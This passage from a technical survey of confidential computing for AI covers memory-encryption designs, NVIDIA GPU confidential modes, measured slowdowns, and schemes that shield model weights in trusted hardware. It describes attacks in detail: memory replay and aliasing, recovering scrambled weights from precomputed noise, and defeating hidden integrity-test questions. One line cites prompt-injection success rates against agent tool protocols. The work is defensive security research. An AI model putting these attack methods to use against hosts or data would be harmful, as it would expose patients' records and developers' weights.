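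Software can make memory writes disappear, as can tampering with the hardware. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) lists an attack in which software changes the settings of the memory modules so that writes do not persist. To guard against this, current Intel servers lock the memory configuration before they enable confidential computing. The three designs rely on the access checks described above to stop a hypervisor from restoring an old ciphertext. Neither measure stops an attacker with hardware on the memory bus from discarding a write after it has left the chip.

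### The counter tree in the first SGX

Intel's original SGX of 2015 did protect against this. Its memory encryption engine kept a 56-bit counter for each block of protected memory and increased it at every write. The engine used the counter and the block's address in the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. It also used the counter to compute an authentication code, which it stored for each block.

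In the consent example, suppose the counter was 7 when the software wrote v1. Writing v2 raises it to 8. If the new ciphertext and its code never reach memory, a later read returns C1 with a code computed for counter 7. The engine checks that code using counter 8 and reports an error.

The counters were also in ordinary memory, so an attacker could discard the write to the counter as well. Intel therefore protected each group of counters with its own code, computed using another counter one level up, and repeated this until the counters at the top were few enough to keep on the chip. To replay old data unnoticed, an attacker at the memory bus would have to replace every counter on the path to the top, including the one on the chip, which they cannot reach.

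Wilke puts the memory overhead of the tree and codes at roughly 25%. Reading or writing one block could also mean fetching several levels of the tree, which slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory. Intel limited protected memory to 256 megabytes, shared by all the enclaves on a machine. The weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, need about sixty times that.

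Johnson and colleagues explain why the tree was hard to enlarge. Adding counters on the chip increases the protected area only in proportion to the space they occupy. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the area by eight, but also adds another possible memory access to each read. With the same storage on the chip, going from 256 megabytes to the maximum of 512 gigabytes per processor that server SGX eventually supported would have taken four more levels. Cloud customers had begun to run whole applications inside enclaves, which made small limits impractical. Intel dropped the tree for servers and adopted the deterministic encryption that TDX now uses, which adds only a small delay to each memory access.

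The tree had also stopped some software attacks, and Intel had to replace those defences one by one. The most serious attack was aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so software can reach an enclave's data through an address outside the protected range. Server SGX uses an ownership bit to catch this, and if an enclave reads a line with the wrong bit, SGX shuts down on that machine. The bit cannot catch aliasing between two addresses inside the protected range. Johnson and colleagues state that no hardware addition could detect that case at run time, so trusted firmware searches for such pairs once, when the server starts.

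Intel did keep replay protection on the link between two processors in the same server. Messages cross that link in sequence, so Intel could encrypt them with counters without storing one for every line of memory. Protecting memory the same way would require counters for billions of lines, kept for as long as the software needs the data.

The table compares the designs' protections against a person with equipment on the memory bus. Arm leaves this protection to the companies that build the chips, although Wilke counts CCA among the designs with deterministic encryption.

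| Design | Hides values | Detects altered ciphertext | Detects stale ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SGX, with counter tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX, as introduced in 2021 | Only from someone who sees each ciphertext once | No | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Only from someone who sees each ciphertext once | No | No |
| Intel TDX, ownership bit only | Only from someone who sees each ciphertext once | No | No |
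| Intel TDX, with authentication codes | Only from someone who sees each ciphertext once | Partly | No |

Intel's authentication codes avoid most of the tree's overhead because they are only 28 bits long and fit into the error-correction space. They leave less room for correcting memory faults, so a cloud company that turns them on gives up some reliability. After a failed check, the hardware permanently disables the affected memory location, which stops an attacker from guessing codes until one works. Intel recommends using the codes particularly against aliasing attacks.

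Without the counter tree, encryption gives little protection if the access checks fail. Wilke demonstrated this on SEV-SNP by briefly tampering with the memory modules so that two addresses led to the same cell. The reverse map table then protected one address while software wrote through the other, and the encryption could not detect the change. Researchers have proposed lower-overhead versions of the tree, but according to Wilke, chip makers have not adopted them.

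## How is the protection extended to GPUs, and how much speed does it cost?

AMD's, Intel's and Arm's protections cover the CPU and its memory, but most of a large model's computation happens on a GPU. When the hospital's summariser runs, the confidential virtual machine receives and decrypts the patient records. But the weights are in the GPU's own memory, and the GPU needs both the weights and the records in plaintext to compute the summary.

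On an ordinary server, the cloud company can read the GPU's memory. The GPU exposes its memory and control registers to the rest of the server through address windows on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. An administrator could therefore read the records once they reach the GPU, without attacking the virtual machine.

Disks and network cards don't raise this problem because they can carry encrypted data without the key, but a GPU needs the key. NVIDIA therefore made the GPU a second protected area and encrypted the traffic between it and the confidential virtual machine. The GPU still depends on the virtual machine, which runs the GPU's driver (the software that controls it). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

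### Inside the H100

Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the H100's confidential mode by watching the system run. (Their study first circulated as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.)

The H100's confidential computing mode begins with a secure boot. The GPU has several small control processors beside its computing cores. The first to start, the Foundation Security Processor, runs only firmware with a valid signature. The driver then loads firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, into shared memory. The cloud company could tamper with the firmware there, but the Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature before the firmware runs, so tampering only stops the GPU from starting.

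Next, the driver and the GPU System Processor set up an encrypted session. They agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can listen to the line. The exchange follows SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for authenticating hardware. They then derive 44 keys from the secret. Most are for the engines that copy data, with separate keys for each direction.

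The GPU also has a firewall that stops the host from using the GPU's address windows to reach the protected part of GPU memory and most control registers. To test it, Gu and colleagues read the whole register window of an H100 with confidential computing mode off and then on, making about 4.2 million reads each time. Turning the mode on cut the share of reads that returned data from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 reads), and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones matter.

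Finally, software in the virtual machine checks a signed report on the GPU's firmware, and the GPU accepts programs only after that check succeeds. A patient's record then travels as follows, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Hopper is the H100's generation):

1. The driver's software encrypts the record and computes an authentication code for the ciphertext.
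2. It writes both to a staging buffer in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The engine checks the code and decrypts the record into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
5. The GPU's cores work on the plaintext there, and the answer returns by the same route in reverse.

A GPU core that has used the protected region can't access memory outside that region. A copy engine can move data out, but it encrypts the data on the way.

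The sender also encrypts each message with a new number, and both ends keep their own count. The same record therefore encrypts differently every time, and an old message sent again fails its check. This gives the traffic the freshness that server memory lacks. It adds little overhead because messages arrive in order, as they do on the link between Intel's processors. An eavesdropper therefore learns less from the staging buffer, which anyone on the host can read, than an interposer could learn over time from the virtual machine's private memory.

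### What the H100 left in plaintext

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU. The memory has no slot where an attacker could insert an interposer, and Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA treats such attacks as out of scope.

The links between GPUs were a bigger gap. A large model does not fit in one H100, so services spread it over several GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. The first software releases gave a confidential virtual machine only one GPU. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that join them. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. An attacker who tapped the links or switches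 could read the intermediate values that the GPUs exchange, and researchers have reconstructed prompts from such values.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but software support came later. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer complained that NVLink was missing from a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The customer was promised support in a later release, and a user eventually confirmed that it worked. For the next generation, NVIDIA advertises the same protection across a whole rack on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page.

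It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its on-package memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that it does. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the encrypted links but don't mention memory encryption, so a developer who needs it would have to ask NVIDIA.

### Direct encrypted links

With the staging buffer, the processor has to encrypt and copy everything in software, and NVIDIA's programmers have to decide how to protect each kind of data, so they can easily miss something. The alternative is to let the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, over a PCIe connection that the hardware encrypts.

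The design combines SPDM with TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which governs how a device joins a TEE, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), which encrypts the PCIe traffic. When the cloud company assigns a GPU to the hospital's virtual machine, a trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the GPU and checks the measurements of its firmware. That component passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the GPU marks its memory requests as trusted, and the processor lets them through to private memory.

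In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the TDX module controls which private pages a device can reach. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, the hardware that checks devices' memory accesses keeps a table of each device's security status. Arm's equivalent for CCA, RME Device Assignment, builds on the same standards.

Direct access requires the hospital to trust the GPU more. A GPU behind a staging buffer receives only what the driver sends it, but a directly connected GPU can access private memory, so a flaw in its firmware could expose more data.

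The necessary support has arrived slowly. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. Gu and colleagues found from NVIDIA's release notes that the company's 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Intel showed TDX Connect as a preview at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a system for which the necessary support was not yet shipping.

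### What outsiders could establish

Most of CUDA, the platform programs use to run on the GPU, is closed source, as is the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues therefore added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel drivers on a server with one H100 assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They also swapped in a modified encryption library to see when the closed software called it, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They found six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

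| Route | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted; queue positions readable and alterable |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Encrypted; large transfers take measurably longer |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted; the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Most data encrypted; one set-up queue exposed, though its commands are signed |
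| Erasing of freed GPU memory | Commands readable but signed; the completion signal is unprotected |
| Application data and programs, through CUDA | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these findings lets the host read a prompt or a weight. The most serious ones concern control of the GPU. By changing the queue positions, a hostile host might make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip the driver's commands, though it can't forge them. The host could also tamper with the signal that tells the driver an erasure has finished. The small processor that does the erasing can decrypt but not encrypt, and the researchers found no explanation for that. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

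The last row matters most to the hospital, because its records and the developer's weights travel through CUDA. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys, which suggests that it encrypts large transfers, but they label the rest of their account speculation. Asad and Grunseid later found more direct evidence on Blackwell. They moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the processor and recorded 8.44 gibibytes passing through the decryption function. This is good evidence that bulk data is encrypted in that direction, but it doesn't cover smaller items, such as the parameters a program passes to the GPU.

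It is also uncertain which of the GPU's control processors sets up the confidential mode. An NVIDIA talk described one processor doing this, and NVIDIA's patents describe another. Gu and colleagues point out that both are inside the trusted boundary, so the answer doesn't affect security.

### Measured speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from zero to about 40%, and most of the variation comes from how a service uses the GPU. The table lists the loss in throughput (tokens or requests completed per second). Batch is the number of requests the GPU processes together.

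| Test | Hardware | Model | Conditions | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2, 7 billion parameters | Varying batch and input length | 4.4–7.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models, 7–8 billion | Swapping models in and out | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 (Blackwell) | Qwen3, 8 billion | Unmodified server software, 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
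| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Adapted software, 1–32 requests | Within noise |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests, long answers | About 3% |
| NVIDIA (the vendor) | HGX B300 server (Blackwell Ultra) | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich rented an H100 GPU from Microsoft's Azure cloud and compared the speed of confidential and ordinary virtual machines. The slowdown was smallest with large batches and long inputs.

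*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a less favourable case. The server offered three models but kept only one on the GPU at a time, so it had to load weights repeatedly. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so the confidential version lost 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the confidential server answered about half the requests in time and the ordinary one 70%. Once a model was loaded, both servers processed requests at the same rate, so the loss came from loading.

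Loading is slow because every byte of the weights passes through the staging buffer. In one test, Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 gigabytes per second from processor to GPU without protection and 3.5 with it. In another, encrypted transfers reached about 10. At the slowest of these speeds, a 16-gigabyte model takes 4.6 seconds to transfer instead of 0.3. Extra processor threads don't help, since each GPU's encrypted session runs on a single core. A service that keeps one model loaded has this delay only when it starts.

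### Why a larger model loses less

Once the weights are loaded, little data crosses to the GPU, and encrypting it takes almost no time. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, traced most of the remaining delay to launching kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. The processor launches many kernels to produce one token for each request in a batch, and each launch command has to cross the encrypted channel. On a B200, a launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

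The researchers then ran Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters at a batch size of 8, using vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Protection reduced throughput from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Each step produces 8 tokens, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds. They reported about 185 launches per step, which at 12.3 microseconds each account for the whole difference.

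The relative slowdown is therefore

slowdown = n × c / t

where n is the number of launches per step, c is the extra time per launch, and t is the time the step takes without protection. The first row below is their measurement. The other two are projections, assuming that computing time grows in proportion to the weights and that launches grow in proportion to the layers (the successive stages of computation in a model).

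| Model | Ordinary step | Added delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, measured | 4.51 ms | 2.28 ms | 51% |
| Four times the weights in the same number of layers | 18.04 ms | 2.28 ms | 13% |
| Twice the weights in twice as many layers | 9.02 ms | 4.56 ms | 51% |

A larger model loses a smaller percentage of its speed when each launch gives the GPU more work. Adding layers of the same size doesn't reduce the percentage, because each new layer adds its own launches. Larger models usually have larger layers as well as more of them, so they usually lose a smaller percentage.

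Larger batches also reduce the relative slowdown, because they give each launch more work. Asad and Grunseid measured this with a 120-billion-parameter model on one B200. When serving 16 requests at once, each step took 12.36 milliseconds without protection and 12.69 with it. With 64 requests, the times were 21.81 and 22.17 milliseconds. The added delay hardly changed, at 0.33 and 0.36 milliseconds, so the slowdown fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

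Programmers can also reduce the number of launches by having CUDA record a sequence of them as a graph and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Real serving software usually records only parts of a step, so vLLM still made about 185 launches.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 is an exception, because its speed loss grew with more requests, from 34% at 16 requests to 39% at 64. The server software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish, and the share of time it was busy fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate thread fixed this. A 72-billion-parameter model on the modified software lost almost no speed, and its largest loss,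 with long inputs and long answers, was 6.5%.

These results differ from the 4–8% that Chrapek and colleagues measured for a model of similar size on an H100. A B200 finishes each step sooner, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the step, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two teams also used different versions of the serving software. Someone choosing a system would have to measure the loss carefully with their own software. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

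NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) covers a larger model on newer hardware, with the software already adapted. It advertises 98% of normal performance, but only 2 of the 14 settings in its results table reached 98%, and the average loss was just under 4%. The loss was at most 3.6% for inputs of 8,192 tokens and reached 7.5% for inputs of 1,024.

### Traffic between GPUs

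Encrypting NVLink traffic adds a delay that does not shrink in the same way. When a service splits each layer of a model across GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their partial results after every layer. Encryption adds about the same delay to every byte they exchange, so the total delay grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

The forum reply about Blackwell had promised that performance would not degrade, because the hardware encrypts at or near the speed of the link. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11–18% in direct transfers between B200s. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. A collective operation that sums results across GPUs slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. (The paper lists this as a 10% loss, but the two speeds give 16%.)

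The effect on a whole service depends on how much of its time goes into such exchanges. Reading a prompt requires large ones, while writing an answer exchanges only a little data per token. With eight B200s, 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the 229-billion-parameter model lost 14.4% of its speed when answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048. Repeated runs with the longer answers gave a loss of about 3%, so single results are uncertain by a couple of percentage points. A hospital that wants short summaries of its records would be nearer the larger loss.

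Using fewer GPUs for each layer reduces the exchange. The same model on four B200s lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. How the work is divided matters more for long inputs. A version that split part of each layer across pairs of GPUs lost 9% with inputs of 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with 32,000. For a different model that avoided this kind of splitting, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same increase in input length.

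Training exchanges more data than answering prompts does. On eight B200s, protection slowed the training of a 41-billion-parameter model by 13% in a standard 16-bit number format and by 24% in an 8-bit one. The 8-bit slowdown was larger because the arithmetic was faster, so communication took up a larger share of each step.

### Running the model on the processor

A small model doesn't always need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 with 7 billion parameters on a server with Intel processors, using 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. With a batch size of 6 on one processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5–10.7% compared with the bare machine, and SGX reduced it by 4.8–6.2%. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from using a virtual machine at all. Compared with an unprotected virtual machine, TDX reduced throughput by 3.0–7.0%.

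The losses were larger when the model ran across two processors, at 12–24% for TDX and up to 230% overhead for SGX. The link between the processors encrypts its traffic, and the software often placed data in memory attached to the wrong processor.

GPUs were much faster, but they also cost more to rent. At Google's cloud prices, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX when requests came one at a time. The difference disappeared at a batch of 128, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. A clinic that sends an occasional short request to a small model might therefore save money by using the processor alone, and it would have one less chip maker to trust. (Intel supported the study and supplied hardware for it.)

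### Across servers

All these measurements cover a single server, but the largest services use many. Some process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they must send the model's working state across the network. Normally a network card fetches the data straight from GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks that on current systems, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends and the encrypted staging buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second for this route, compared with 40 on machines without protection. Asad and Grunseid did not measure a service split this way, but they expect TDISP to remove the detour once both the GPU and the network card support it.

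## What other designs have researchers proposed, and how do surveys of the field judge them?

Researchers were running AI models in protected hardware years before NVIDIA sold a confidential GPU. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 140 works, concentrating on Intel's SGX in the cloud and Arm's TrustZone on phones and other devices. It groups them into three topics: attacks and defences, arrangements between parties that distrust each other, and the engineering needed to fit machine learning into a TEE. Much of the engineering dealt with the small size of enclaves. Programmers had to split their data into smaller batches and adapt large software frameworks that were not written for enclaves.

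In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) classified techniques by whether they keep data and models secret or ensure that the computation is correct. They also found that TEEs had too few resources for machine learning. Among other directions, they proposed running only part of the computation inside the TEE, which other researchers had already begun to do.

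### Checking an untrusted GPU

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured the remaining steps at about 1.5% of the computation in one image-recognition network. Their system keeps those steps in an SGX enclave and sends the multiplications to an ordinary GPU in the same machine. The operator controls that GPU and could alter its results, so the enclave must check them with less work than the multiplications would take.

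Slalom uses a test that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns Y and claims that Y = WX, where W holds the weights and X the inputs. The enclave draws a secret row of random numbers, r, and checks whether

(rW)X = rY

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let the input be (5, 6). The correct answer is (17, 39). If r is (2, 7), then rW is (23, 32). The left side is 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 = 307, and the right side is 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307. If the GPU had returned (17, 40), the right side would be 314 and the enclave would reject the answer.

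Multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by one input vector takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, multiplications of single numbers. The weights don't change between inputs, so the enclave can compute rW once in advance and store it as a row of 4,096 numbers. Each check then takes 4,096 multiplications for each side of the equation, or 8,192 in total, about 2,000 times fewer than the full multiplication.

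A wrong answer can still pass by luck. If the GPU's answer differs from the correct one by d, it passes only if r × d = 0. At least one entry of d is not zero, and whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of the corresponding entry makes r × d zero. So if the enclave picks each entry of r at random from N values, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 1/N. Tramèr and Boneh used about a million values and ran the check twice, which lowers the probability to about one in a trillion per layer and below 1 in 22 billion for a 50-layer network. The enclave must keep r secret from the GPU, which could otherwise return an error that passes.

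Slalom can also hide the input x. The enclave adds a random mask m and sends x + m to the GPU, which returns W(x + m) = Wx + Wm. The enclave then subtracts Wm, which it computed beforehand. Each mask can be used safely only once, and computing Wm takes the full 16.8 million multiplications, so the enclave does no less work, though it can do it during quiet periods.

On the networks Tramèr and Boneh tested, their design had 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave, or 4 to 11 times with hidden inputs. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. Language models would benefit less from the precomputation, because their attention step multiplies matrices that the model has just computed from the prompt.

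Slalom also leaves the weights visible to the machine's operator, so it suits services whose operator owns the model or whose model is public.

### Hiding part of a model

Other researchers tried to hide a model's weights by keeping only the sensitive ones in a TEE. They mostly considered models that a developer installs on a customer's device, where the customer might copy them. Running the whole model in the device's TEE can make it about 50 times slower.

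Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested how much such designs protect. Published designs put one of the following in the TEE:

- the layers nearest the output
- the layers nearest the input
- randomly chosen layers in between
- the largest weights
- the steps other than matrix multiplication, with the weights outside scrambled

The researchers implemented one design of each kind and attacked each using public information. Developers often start from a public model and train it further on private data. An attacker can therefore combine the exposed weights with the public model, then train the combined model on the protected model's answers to a limited number of queries.

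Copies stolen from partially protected models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was in the TEE. With no protection, stolen copies were 4.24 times as accurate, so partial protection closed only about 10–15% of the gap between no protection and full protection. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the extended study, covered more cases and found a range of 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 without protection, so at least one design gave almost no protection.

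Zhang's team blamed the order of the steps. The developers had trained the model before dividing it, so the private data had already influenced weights throughout it. Shielding more of the model helped, but the right amount differed between models and datasets, and finding it each time would take too many experiments.

Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU, adds small private slices, and trains only the slices on the private data. An algorithm then shrinks the slices as much as possible without losing accuracy. All the slices run in the TEE, so the GPU holds only weights that anyone could download. In the team's tests, TEESlice protected the model as well as running all of it in the TEE did, with less than a tenth of the earlier designs' overhead and no loss of accuracy. The 2024 version extends the method to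 language models adapted with LoRA, a common technique that trains small add-on matrices.

TEESlice protects only what a developer adds to a public model. A company that trained its entire model from scratch has no public part to leave outside the trusted execution environment.

Such a company can instead scramble all the weights. In TransLinkGuard, the developer shuffles them into a secret order stored only in the TEE. The TEE adds random noise to hide the data it sends to the GPU, much as in Slalom, and must then remove the noise's effect from the answer. Computing that effect from scratch for every query would be too slow, so fast implementations prepare a small fixed set of noise vectors and mix them in new random proportions each time.

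Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke this shortcut. If there are ten noise vectors, every mixture of them lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while the data have thousands of dimensions. An attacker who records enough queries can find that space, separate out the noise and recover the secret order. The researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

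They used the same weakness against two systems, Soter and TSQP, that mix hidden test questions into the GPU's work to catch tampering. An attacker who can recognise the test questions can answer them correctly and alter everything else. Both attacks work even if the TEE is perfect, so better hardware would not stop them.

Scrambling schemes have since gone through several rounds of attack and repair. The ArrowMatch attack worked out the order of shuffled weights by comparing them with a public model. To counter this, ArrowCloak mixes a secret vector into the weights before shuffling them. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presented an attack that breaks ArrowCloak. In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* described a general attack on schemes of this kind and two new constructions meant to resist it, which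 other researchers have had little time to attack.

Confidential GPUs removed most of the reason for splitting a model in a data centre, since the whole model can run under protection, often with little loss of speed, but the reason remains on consumer devices. Li and colleagues note that in June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, more than 15 times as much as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has no confidential mode. However, the customer has physical access to the device, and Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their analysis, so a developer with very valuable weights would do better to keep them off customers' devices.

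### Protected accelerators

NVIDIA's design is one of many for protecting accelerators, the specialised chips that speed up work such as AI. For *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) read the first 200 results of a Google Scholar search, followed the references in both directions, and selected 51 designs, 41 of them from 2022 or later. They classify 16 as host-side, 31 as accelerator-side and 4 as mixed, based on where the components that control the protection sit.

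StrongBox, a host-side design, protects the GPU in Arm devices such as phones, where the GPU and the processor share main memory. The ordinary operating system still manages the GPU, although the design treats that system as untrusted. Arm's monitor restricts access to a confidential task's memory, checks the task's integrity and handles its encryption. StrongBox needs no new hardware, but it adds about 1,200 lines of code to the monitor, where any bug would be serious.

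Graviton, an accelerator-side design from 2018, is the oldest of the 51. It changes the GPU's command processor, which receives instructions from the driver, so that the processor controls the protected memory. The user's program runs in an SGX enclave and sends the GPU encrypted commands with authentication codes. Wang and colleagues warn that protecting commands one at a time doesn't protect their order, so a hostile host could rearrange the steps of a model even if it can't forge them. They put the H100 in the same category.

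Mixed designs divide control between the processor and the accelerator. Three of the four are the direct encrypted links from Intel, AMD and Arm. The fourth, sNPU, is an academic design for a neural-network chip attached to a processor that uses the openly specified RISC-V architecture. In sNPU, a monitor on the processor handles encryption and memory allocation, and added circuits on the accelerator isolate its tasks.

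Most of this work is hard to reuse. Of the 51 designs, 43 support only one kind of accelerator, 40 support only one processor architecture, and only 12 have public source code. One exception, ccAI, puts its security hardware on the connection between the processor and the accelerator, so neither chip has to change. Its developers used it with accelerators from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame.

Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 51 designs leave data exposed to physical attacks because some memory or connection lacks encryption. Many accelerators have separate memory chips on the circuit board, where an attacker could probe them. The researchers consider the risk minimal when the memory is inside the chip package, as on the H100.

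Adding the missing encryption can slow the system down. Processors read memory 64 bytes at a time, while accelerators read kilobytes or megabytes. If an accelerator copies the processor's scheme, every large read also has to fetch many small counters and authentication codes. Using larger blocks avoids this, but the two chips then have to convert between their schemes. In a simulation with language models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, this conversion added 48–73% to the time before the first token and 40–45% to the time for the remaining tokens. The simulation assumed fixed encryption delays on a simplified chip, so these figures are better evidence of the problem than of any product's speed.

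Attestation was missing even more often. Of the 44 accelerator devices used in these designs, 34 had none, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had built complete mechanisms. Without attestation, an attacker could replace the accelerator's firmware or imitate the device in software. The list includes gaming cards more than a decade old, though, so it reflects the hardware in researchers' laboratories better than the hardware cloud companies run.

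The survey also measured how much software a protected accelerator adds to the TCB. NVIDIA's open kernel driver has about 1.4 million lines, of which roughly 9,600 implement the H100's confidential mode. If the driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, the user has to trust all of it. Wang and colleagues argue that this trust is often unnecessary, because a driver can allocate memory and schedule tasks without reading their contents. Honeycomb, a host-side design for AMD GPUs, instead checks GPU programs before they run.

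### Administrators inside the virtual machine

Even a protected virtual machine and GPU may not keep out the people who manage the software. Many companies use Kubernetes to start and manage programs across many servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. In the hospital example, such an administrator could read patient records without attacking the hardware.

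EnclaveX gives the decryption keys to one program rather than the whole virtual machine. A key service running in a TEE first checks reports from the virtual machine and the GPU. A module in the virtual machine's operating system then computes a hash of the AI program, and the service releases the keys only if the hash matches the customer's policy. EnclaveX also disables the operating system's functions for copying out a program's memory. The barrier between the administrator and the program is still mostly software, so a flaw in the operating system could give the administrator access to the program.

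The team tested EnclaveX with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 GPU with Intel TDX. Its extra check on the program added no measurable delay compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. However, for a model this small, the confidential virtual machine itself had a large throughput overhead compared with an unprotected one, at 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64.

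### What recent surveys find unsolved

Broader surveys find progress but no design that suits every use. *Confidential Computing Techniques in Neural Network Training and Inference*, a review from the Harbin Institute of Technology published in April 2026, covers both trusted hardware and cryptography and concludes that it is still difficult to balance efficiency, security and generality with existing methods. *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning*, by Zobaed and Salehi, covers small machines near the user as well as data centres. These machines can keep data on the owner's premises but have little computing power and are easier to reach physically. Zobaed and Salehi call for more robust attestation and more work on the vulnerabilities of existing TEEs.

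In their survey of AI agents, Forough and colleagues scored seven systems on the nine security goals. Omega, which runs agents in AMD confidential virtual machines and checks tools before agents use them, did best, covering five goals directly and four partially. No system covered freshness or side-channel resistance more than partially.

Forough and colleagues recommend protecting the most valuable parts of an agent instead of putting everything in one TEE. This works only if the secrets are confined to the protected part, so the attacks on split models are a reason for caution.

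They list six open problems:

- **Long-term memory.** No deployed system protects the databases in which agents store and search past information.
- **Communication between agents and tools.** The common protocols have no built-in attestation. In one analysis of 847 attack scenarios, the design of a widely used tool protocol, MCP, raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23–41%.
- **Side channels.** Nobody has systematically studied what a language model's regular, token-by-token memory accesses reveal from inside a TEE.
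- **Speed at scale.** Measurements are scarce for models above 405 billion parameters and for many agents sharing one GPU.
- **Regulation.** European rules require companies to protect sensitive data and document how they do it, but no standard says which technical evidence would satisfy a regulator.
- **Chains of agents.** Attestation normally lets one party check one TEE. If a user checks agent A, and A checks agent B, no current TEE has a built-in way to tell the user whether to trust B.

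## How can a remote user check what is running, and can the check be fooled?

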